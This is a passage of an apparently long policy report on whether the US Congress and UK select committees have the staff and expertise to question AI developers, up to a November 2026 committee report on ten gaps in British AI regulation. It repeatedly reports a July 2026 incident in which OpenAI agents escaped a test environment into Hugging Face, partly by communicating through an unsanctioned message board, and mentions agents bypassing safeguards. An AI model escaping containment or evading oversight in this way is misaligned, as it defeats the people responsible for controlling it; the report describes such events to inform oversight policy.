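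*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, used one AI model to search for each member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, fewer than one in 25, appeared to take AGI seriously. Even among those, about a third worried mainly about losing a race with China.

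The author calls the scores noisy, and some of the evidence is thin. For example, the survey quotes Eric Burlison, a Republican, as saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which almost any member might say. Members may also hold views they have never stated in public. The survey is a useful rough guide to how few members had spoken up by the start of 2026, but a difference of five or ten members either way would not be meaningful.

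### What the counts leave out

A count of mentions gives a passing remark the same weight as an hour of questioning. In June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played the House committee on China a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He went on to say that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A search for "rogue AI" would count this as attention to loss of control, but most of his argument was about China. He was also working on a bill to require that AGI share human values, so he may well have cared about both. Mixing the two topics was common. A witness at three AI hearings, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, judged in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI.

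Measures of attention also depend on what a researcher searches for. *Hearings*, an unofficial online tracker, lists congressional meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it included a hearing on adding judges to the Supreme Court, because the subcommittee responsible also covers AI. A tracker of hearings can also miss other discussions, such as a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026, where, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the talk turned to existential fears. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes researchers who thought a few lines of code would show how British MPs discuss AI, but who spent half a year deciding what to filter out and where to set cut-offs.

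Word counts may also be becoming a less useful measure of attention, because AI makes text quicker to produce. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15 percent of motions in the UK Parliament contained at least one paragraph written by AI, as did more than 9 percent in Sweden. A motion that a member generated in a minute and nobody read adds to the word count even though it took up almost no attention.

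Transcripts record who spoke but not who attended, so Hansard would look much the same for an AI debate with fifteen members present as for one with two hundred. ControlAI's 279 briefings took up legislators' time but appear in no official record. Staff time also goes unrecorded, although a committee clerk who spends three weeks preparing questions for an AI company probably contributes more to scrutiny than a dozen speeches.

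A word count also does not show whether a debate led to anything. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. Votes cannot be held there, according to Parallel Parliament, but the debate's words would be counted in the same way as those of a debate on an amendment that became law.

All these figures also end before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied, for example, end in April. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The trade press was by then attributing Congress's interest in AI to cyberattacks by AI agents, as in IAPP's *Autonomous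 cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Legislators have probably devoted a larger share of their words to the gravest risks since July 2026 than in any period researchers have measured.

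## Who in a legislature knows enough to question an AI developer?

Any member of a legislature can ask OpenAI why its models broke into Hugging Face. Since the company had described the test environment as "highly isolated", the useful follow-up questions are which internet connections the engineers had left open, who was watching, and how long they took to notice. A senator with five minutes will ask these only if an aide has written them down, and that aide probably also covers broadband and space.

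### Who works for the members

Congress has by far the largest staff of the three legislatures. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports 1,170 House committee staff in 2023, about 55 per committee. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) reports 1,194 Senate committee staff in 2022, just under 60 per committee. Neither chamber seems to keep an official total, so both counts come from telephone directories and may miss some staff and include others who had left.

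Most staff on a congressional committee work for one party or the other, and the majority usually hires about two thirds of them. The House science committee had 44 staff in 2023, so perhaps fifteen worked for the minority, and they had to cover space, energy research and weather forecasting as well as AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that only 2 percent of congressional staff have PhDs, though this is a crude measure of expertise, since many good AI engineers don't have PhDs.

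Members also have personal staff, about fifteen for each member of the House, but these staff spend much of their time on constituents. Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year, according to Noveck's December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. That averages about 7,500 a year for each of the roughly 10,800 people in members' personal offices, or thirty every working day.

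Three agencies work for Congress as a whole. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes confidential analysis for members, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. CRS had 609 staff in 2015 (Brookings, *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946*, 2017) and a budget of about $136 million in the 2026 fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*). GAO is much bigger, with 3,353 staff and $811.9 million from Congress in 2026, according to testimony by its acting head (Brown, *Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Only a small part of GAO works on science and technology.

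In the UK Parliament, a departmental select committee has a handful of staff, who serve all its members regardless of party. It can also pay specialist advisers, usually academics, by the day. The Commons and Lords Libraries write briefings and answer members' questions. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989 and shared by both Houses, explains scientific subjects in short papers, including several on AI. PhD students on three-month fellowships write many of the office's papers, and research councils pay for most of the fellowships.

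The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) dates from 2013. At the Parliament's technology assessment body, STOA, a panel of members chooses the subjects and a small secretariat commissions studies on them from universities and institutes.

The American figures in the table are published. The British and European ones are approximate, good enough to compare scale but not to measure change.

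| | UK Parliament | European Parliament | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per committee | Roughly 6 to 10 | Roughly 10 to 20 | House: about 55 (2023, Petersen); Senate: about 60 (2022, Petersen and Wolanin) |
| Research service | Commons and Lords Libraries: dozens of researchers | EPRS: a few hundred staff | CRS: 609 staff (2015, Brookings); $136.1 million (fiscal 2026, House Appropriations Committee) |
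| Technology assessment | POST: one or two dozen staff, plus visiting PhD students | STOA: a panel of members with a small secretariat | GAO's science team: 157 staff (2023, Brennan Center) |
| Where the money for technology assessment comes from | The two Houses' running costs | The Parliament's own budget, about €2.5 billion in 2025 | GAO's budget, $811.9 million (fiscal 2026, Brown) |

The gap between Congress and the British and European parliaments is smaller than it looks. British civil servants and the European Commission draft most of the laws that their parliaments consider, while Congress has to write its own. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this point in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. An American committee aide may spend a month on the wording of a bill, which a British committee clerk rarely has to do.

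The British government exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for researchers. But a select committee that asks AISI whether ministers are managing AI risks well is relying on experts who work for those ministers.

### How much staff Congress has lost

People who say Congress has gutted its own expertise quote figures between 33 and 45 percent. The figures differ because they cover different staff and start from different years, and one doesn't match the data behind it. The "counts" column uses directory counts for Noveck's figure and the one below it, and Brookings' tables for the others.

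| Figure | Quoted by | Staff it covers | Counts | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees 33% below 1994 | R Street Institute | House and Senate | 3,141 (1993) to 2,115 (2015) | 33% |
| Committees about 40% below 1980 | Noveck | House only | 1,991 to 1,170 (2023) | 41% |
| The same with the Senate added | Nobody | House and Senate | 3,298 to 2,364 (2022–23) | 28% |
| Support agencies down 39% since 1994 | R Street Institute | CRS, GAO, CBO and a technology office closed in 1995 | 6,166 (1993) to 3,833 (2015) | 38% |
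| Support agencies down 45% since the mid-1970s | Noveck | CRS, GAO and CBO | 5,839 (1975) to 3,833 (2015) | 34% |

Noveck applied the 40 percent figure to committee staff in general, but her source covers only the House. Senate committees lost 9 percent of their staff between 1980 and 2022 and have more staff now than in 1994.

R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* gives a fall of 33 percent, which matches the staff tables in Brookings (2017), drawn from the chambers' own staff and spending records. The telephone directories show a fall of 23 percent for the same years, so the estimate differs by ten percentage points depending on the source.

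The 45 percent figure appears in Brookings' *Vital Stats* (2017), a blog post about the same data, and seems to be a mistake, since Brookings' own table shows a fall of 34 percent. GAO accounts for 1,916 of the 2,006 lost posts, so Congress mostly lost auditors. CRS shrank from 741 to 609, and CBO grew.

The House made most of its cuts in a single year, when its committee staff fell from 1,947 to 1,258 after Republicans won the chamber in the 1994 elections. Committee staffing has never recovered. But funding for the legislative branch rose from $4.4 billion in 2016 to $7.1 billion in 2026, not adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Noveck says that 27 percent of the budget goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation.

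### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose sole job was to explain technology to it. A committee chair would ask for a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. Staff then worked with a panel of outside experts, some from industry. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress received a summary.

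OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer, and cost $22 million a year when it closed. At that rate, a report cost nearly $700,000 on average, though some were quick reactions and others were long studies. During the Clean Air Act debates, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and ran models so that committees in both chambers could compare the effects of different clauses. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who sat on OTA's board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress".

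The new Republican majority had promised smaller government, and its leader, Newt Gingrich, wanted Congress to start with itself. OTA was an easy target because it had 143 staff and few voters had heard of it. Critics complained that its big studies were too slow, often taking more than a year, and that GAO, CRS or the National Academies could do the same work. Congress stopped funding OTA but left its founding law in place. OTA was a small part of the cuts, and GAO lost about 900 posts between 1995 and 1996, but no other agency did OTA's job.

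OTA might have been too slow to help much with AI. A study begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and finished eighteen months later would have described models that their developers had already replaced. But such offices can work faster. Transformer notes that Germany's equivalent, which never closed, published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023, making it larger than OTA had been. By 2022 the team had produced 46 assessments and short explainers. In 2025 GAO published an assessment of the effects of generative AI. The next assessments Brown names are on hydrogen energy, water quality sensors and critical minerals. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for OTA.

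The team's future also depends on a dispute between GAO and the Trump administration that has little to do with technology. GAO has accused the administration of breaking budget laws, and the administration replies that GAO has no authority over it. In 2025 GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that a proposed cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, 63 percent of the workforce, and undo Congress's instructions to build up scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported. Congress kept GAO's funding flat instead.

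The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026 with a bill to cut GAO's budget by $200 million, or a quarter. It voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to give GAO more. In November Senate Republicans proposed raising GAO's budget by nearly 6 percent, to $860 million (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Even with that increase, GAO expects to shrink to 3,210 staff, because its costs have grown faster than its funding.

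### Who fills the gap

Fellowships place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices for about a year, usually at no cost to the office. The Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains people who already work for Congress or the administration. It also helps run a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, says staff come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

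Foundations and technology companies pay for much of this. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that is much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Later that year Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AI fellows whom a scientific association had placed in Senate offices.

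The two reports raise different worries. A fellow whose salary comes partly from AI companies might go easy on them without meaning to. Critics of Horizon feared that its fellows would steer Congress towards hypothetical disasters and away from harms people already suffer. In either case, the member may not know which questions the fellow didn't think to suggest.

Permanent staff have mixed loyalties too. Furnas and LaPira's *Congressional Brain Drain* reports that about half of the congressional staff who plan to move to the private sector want to become lobbyists. An aide drafting hard questions for Google may hope to work for one of its lobbying firms in two years.

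Companies also brief members and staff directly. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money ($45 million), though much of Meta's and Google's spending goes on subjects other than AI. Donor-funded think tanks and campaign groups such as ControlAI also brief members.

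The Brennan Center's example of what can go wrong is a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors that Boeing built for the government on the Mexican border. Boeing told Congress in 2007 that it was using proven technology. Signs of technical trouble appeared that year, but members apparently never raised them in their oversight of the project. The government cancelled the fence in 2011, after spending nearly $1 billion. A committee is in much the same position when an AI company tells it that a model is safe, because it has few technical staff of its own to check the claim.

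Outside advice also tends to divide the parties. In 2017 a House science subcommittee invited three witnesses who doubted the scientific consensus on climate change, and Democratic staff looked for the loudest opponent they could find in response. Congressional staff of both parties trust Congress's support agencies more. In one study that the Brennan Center cites, even the most ideological staff trusted these agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics.

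Legislators still need to hear from outsiders, including AI companies, because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for those companies and Congress can't match their pay. Thomas Coleman, a former Republican congressman, told the Brennan Center that CRS gave him good background but that he often needed other experts for a full briefing. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts and also makes money from the chip sales that Congress regulates. Its engineers are a much better source on how a chip works than on whether the government should restrict its export.

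Kosar similarly thinks fellowships do good, especially when fellows stay on in government, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself. He also points out that voters think Congress has too many staff already, so few members want to argue for more.

It is a crime for a witness to knowingly lie to a congressional committee, but not for a lobbyist to leave out an awkward fact in an informal conversation. By Lupia and McCubbins' reasoning, members should therefore give more weight to what a company says in a hearing, where lying carries a penalty.

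### Could AI do the reading?

Staff who are short of time might use AI to read for them. CRS, which has a backlog of bill summaries, tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that its director, Karen Donfried, gave the figure to a House committee on 25 June 2026. She asked for $1.6 million a year to pay for better models and five data scientists and developers.

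The success rate is surprisingly low given what AI models could do by mid-2026. The trial ran for two years, so some of the models were probably out of date by the end. CRS was also planning to test ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI in the 2027 fiscal year, which suggests it had not yet tried their latest versions. Its standard is also strict, because members expect to rely on CRS summaries without checking them. So the result shows CRS could not hand the job to the models it tried, but it is weak evidence about what the best models can do.

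In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried explains that CRS now wants AI to help with single steps of the work, such as spotting which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, has separately asked for $5.4 million to build its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

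Members' offices are already using AI. In a statement published by the Committee on House Administration, its chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's staff that summarises a bill, suggests tactics for the floor and drafts an assessment of the bill's effects for less than a dollar. In the statement, he didn't mention the tool's accuracy. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why the summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded". She said that most staff use AI.

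Using AI tools may work well enough for routine bills. Using them to prepare questions for an AI company is more awkward, because the tools offices use most come from companies Congress is supposed to scrutinise. An aide who asks ChatGPT for hard questions about OpenAI may well get good ones, but cannot easily tell what it left out.

### Does more staff bring better oversight?

In a 2016 survey, 81 percent of senior congressional staff said that access to good non-partisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. These answers show that staff want more help, but not what they would do with it.

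The Brennan Center cites studies that link research language in bills to their success. In one, bills that used such language were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82 percent more likely to become law. In another, on behavioural health, bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to pass. These studies count words in bills, and none of them measures staff. A senior member with a serious bill will often have both better drafters and more votes, so the research language may have had little effect by itself. Passing a bill also doesn't show that a legislature can question a company well.

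Better evidence comes from Bolton and Thrower's *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), a study of American executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They treated the mid-1940s, when Congress was building up its committees and staff, as the point when it became strong enough to resist presidents. Before then, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled Congress, but afterwards they issued fewer when it did. This fits the idea that staff and expertise help a legislature to restrain the executive, but a lot else changed in the 1940s. A legislature can also watch a president more easily than a private company's training run.

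Staff cuts do not always prevent aggressive oversight. The US House of Representatives cut its committee staff by a third in 1995, yet in the following years its main oversight committee issued about a thousand subpoenas, mostly in investigations of President Clinton and his party. The majority was determined to investigate them, so it found the staff to do it. Those investigations were mostly about money and conduct, which lawyers can pursue without much technical help, but an inquiry into why an AI agent left its test environment would need people who can read the logs.

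There seems to be no direct test of whether technical staff make a committee better at questioning AI companies, but one should be possible. Fellowship schemes put technologists in some congressional offices and not others every year, so a researcher could compare members' questions before and after a fellow arrived with those of similar members who never had one.

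## What have British select committees done on advanced AI?

British select committees, each with a handful of staff, have examined AI for roughly ten years. For most of that time they treated loss of control and other severe risks as a side issue. The first committee report mainly about frontier AI safety seems to have come in November 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

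### The Lords in 2018

In June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the technology's "economic, ethical and social implications". Its report, *AI in the UK* (April 2018), drew on evidence from more than fifty witnesses. The committee wanted ethics at the centre of AI's development and proposed a code of five principles, one of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

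Most of the report deals with data, jobs, health care and the British AI industry. This is unsurprising, since the committee published it two months before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

The committee came closest to the gravest risks when it discussed weapons. Britain's armed forces defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's intent, and the committee objected that this was a far more demanding definition than other governments used. The government replied in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it. The reply came on 28 June, twelve days after the usual two-month deadline. The Lords debated the committee's report in November, seven months after publication, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018).

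### Two inquiries after ChatGPT

The Commons science committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out. The inquiry ran for nineteen months, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

The interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), listed twelve challenges, with the "existential challenge" last, after others such as copyright, liability and employment. In the summary published by Wired-Gov, the committee said that "some people think" AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, governance needs to protect national security.

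The committee was much firmer about timing. It wanted a "tightly focused" AI law in the King's Speech of November 2023, the government's list of bills for the coming year. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that an election was coming and that, if the government missed this chance, Britain could not pass such a law until the end of 2025. The government left it out, and Britain still had no such law in late 2026, so the delay was longer than the committee had warned.

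The day after the King's Speech, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a week earlier. The transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), numbers the questions from the start of the inquiry. The last one that day was question 755, so the committee plainly found time for AI, whatever its other limits.

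At Bletchley Park, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee said in its final report that the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, had been unable to get access to some of those models. The committee asked the government to identify any developer that had refused. But it published the report on 28 May 2024, during an election campaign and two days before Parliament dissolved. The committee's announcement, carried in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the recommendations to whoever won the election.

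The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee studied large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in an inquiry that began in July 2023. With a staff of three, it heard 41 witnesses and published *Large Language Models and Generative AI* in February 2024.

According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, the committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and might distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and images of child abuse. It thought catastrophe less likely than these harms but would not rule it out, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and nobody had good early-warning signs. Lord Strasburger, who was more worried, later pointed the House to a paragraph in which the committee accepted that the chance of an existential catastrophe was above zero but did not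 expect one within three years.

Even so, the committee recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Evidently, legislators can want such tests because of lesser harms, without believing that AI might end humanity.

It also warned the government about regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the official body that supervises them, and asked for more transparency from the science department and the institute. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, nearly ten months after publication and under a different government. In Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a member of the committee repeats the call for tests but stresses that they must be proportionate. Neither government made the tests compulsory.

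### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each House. It opened its AI inquiry in July 2025 and held ten evidence sessions, with witnesses from Google, Microsoft and Meta among others. It also received more than 70 written submissions.

The last oral witness in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, on 25 February 2026, was Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister with responsibility for AI. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer, asked which British regulators could block an AI system from being deployed. Narayan gave one example, a data law that sets conditions for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check after a product's release whether it complies with the law.

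She pointed out that medicines need approval before release. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that AISI already assessed models before release and helped developers reduce the risks. He called the Bletchley Park summit an elite conversation about "super long-term risk" and welcomed that governments were now talking about harms people already experience, such as violence against women and girls.

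Dame Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the Commons science committee, attended as a guest and reminded Narayan that her committee's predecessor had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples are harms that have already happened, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator with strong sanctions, and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

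It had finished hearing witnesses five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and it acknowledged that much had happened since. The government's reply was due in mid-November.

Other committees have looked at AI in the areas their departments cover. The Treasury Committee spent a year on AI in financial services, according to GRIP's *UK regulators must do more to tackle AI risks to financial services*. The Business and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, studied AI and the workforce from April to July 2026. Byrne began the final session, on 8 July, by asking Narayan about economic growth and how far Britain should rely on American technology, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He was asking about AI catastrophe three months later.

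### How Onwurah's committee lost AI

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet.

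A departmental select committee depends on its department, so the abolition of DSIT threatened Onwurah's committee. She warned that the new departments "may lack capacity" to give these subjects enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). On 4 August, the committee was complaining that nobody had confirmed which minister was responsible for what, according to *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Three secretaries of state sent it a joint letter about the changes on 8 September.

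By then Onwurah had written to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. Her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), describes how several OpenAI agents had got round their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked what the break-in meant for Britain's safety framework, what developers had to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements.

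In the same letter, Onwurah asked about Matt Clifford, who had given evidence in November 2023. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, much of it on AI. She asked what assessment of the conflict of interest had been made before he was allowed to stay, and what protections would stop people from sharing commercially valuable information obtained through ARIA's work.

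She asked for answers by 18 September. The Commons was due to change its standing orders four days earlier. As Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains, the change gave scrutiny of the new department to Byrne's committee, renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee, whose official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, a small body that advises ministers.

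On 15 September her committee took evidence on the abolition. The witnesses included the president of the Royal Society and the Tony Blair Institute's senior director of AI, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

A narrow remit doesn't necessarily stop a committee from examining AI. The Commons made the same change after an earlier reorganisation, in 2009, according to the Hansard Society, and the committee it created then opened the AI governance inquiry in October 2022, before the science department existed. Onwurah can also open an inquiry into AI, but she no longer chairs the committee to which the responsible department answers, and she would have to persuade ministers that her questions fall within her remit.

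The arrangement also weakens scrutiny by giving one committee more to cover. Eleven MPs used to examine the science department alone, and another eleven examined business and trade. Now Byrne's committee of eleven covers the enlarged department, which is responsible for trade, small firms, employment rights and research as well as its share of AI policy. The Cabinet Office, where Narayan holds his other post, is a separate department.

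### The session of 13 October

Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September, two days after the planned change. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

Byrne's committee had meanwhile invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed some possible questions. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Another was whether they would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and signs that human control was failing. It is harder for a company to avoid answering such questions than a request for its views on safety.

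All four companies sent someone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows three panels that afternoon, each about an hour long.

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
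| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete, director of AISI; senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department |

The order of the panels was clever, because the committee could put the former employees' claims to the companies straight away and then ask officials about what both groups had said. It also partly made up for the shortage of technical staff, since the first panel had expertise that the members lacked.

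Kokotajlo told the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He had resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe that it would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence. He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that some internal research and forecasts had been kept from publication. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

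Both men worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. Their evidence about pressure on staff is first-hand, but their views on the risks of the models of October 2026 are expert opinions, much like an outside researcher's.

Each company had about fifteen minutes, including questions. Three of the four witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, so a question about network connections or monitoring logs would probably have got a promise to answer in writing later. Anthropic's witness sits in the House of Lords and used to be chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up AISI. Both this witness and Clifford worked on AI or at the centre of government under Sunak and now represent Anthropic. This doesn't show that either acted improperly, but it is close to what the peers had worried about in 2024.

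The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry. In the announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" about the rules and said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. This is the chairman's own summary, and launch statements tend to be dramatic, but the officials' admission is consistent with Narayan's letter.

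The inquiry has no planned end. The committee intends to publish short reports on particular questions, keep track of what ministers and companies promise, and follow up. This would fix a problem with the earlier inquiries, which ended with a report that usually left nobody responsible for checking what came of it.

### Guardrails for growth

The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November, five weeks after the session and a day before the Commons held a general debate on the emerging risks of advanced AI.

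| Inquiry | Time from start to final report | Oral evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lords, AI (2018) | Nearly 10 months | More than 50 witnesses |
| Commons, governance of AI (2024) | 19 months | More than 750 questions |
| Lords, large language models (2024) | 7 months | 41 witnesses |
| Joint committee, human rights (2026) | 14 months | 10 sessions |
| Commons, AI safety and security (2026) | 5 weeks to the first report | 11 witnesses on the first afternoon |

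The report was the committee's eleventh in a session about half a year old. The committee drew partly on its workforce inquiry, and the Commons Library had published a briefing on AI safety the day before the October hearing. Still, the discussion of the ten gaps takes up only about fourteen pages, which is enough to tell ministers what is missing but not to settle how a law should define it.

The committee's argument starts from growth, as its report's title suggests. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that people and businesses will adopt it only if they trust it. AI agents have damaged that trust by escaping from test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards. This is a natural argument for a business committee to put to a government keen on growth. Its weak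 point is that people often adopt technology they don't much trust, so a minister could accept the aim of growth and doubt that safety laws are needed to reach it.

The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. The right-hand column of the table puts each in practical terms.

| Gap | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Each developer decides for itself how much danger is too much |
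| 2. Legal powers of access to models | AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees |
| 3. Independent verification | No outsider has to check a company's claim that its model is safe |
| 4. Controls on training, internal use and containment | A company can run a powerful model in-house without meeting a legal standard for containing it |
| 5. Evidence of safety before release | A developer need not show that a model is safe before selling it |
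| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | A developer whose agents escape from a test need not tell the government |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Officials who think a model is dangerous can only ask the company to withdraw it |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and can never take them back |
| 9. Liability and redress | A person harmed by AI may find that nobody is clearly responsible |
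| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reports a danger risks her career |

The fourth gap matters most for loss of control. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from April, Narayan gives the government's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", such as in a hospital or a bank. That works for a biased recruitment tool, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when they had no customers, so regulation at the point of use would not have covered them.

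The sixth and tenth gaps concern who reports dangers. A duty to report incidents and better protection for employees would make Parliament less dependent on companies choosing to disclose their accidents, and on people like Kokotajlo and Adler, who had already left OpenAI when they spoke to MPs.

The seventh and eighth are harder for Britain to fix alone. Most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model to British customers, but could not stop it from training one in California, where an escape would be just as dangerous to people in Britain. It also could not stop a Chinese developer from putting a model's weights online. The committee wants Britain to pursue an international convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency, and has asked for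 evidence on how to do so.

It recommends combining this with four other approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misusing models. The legal duty would help with the first gap, because Parliament would not have to foresee every danger. But a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, with very little precedent.

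### Who would enforce it?

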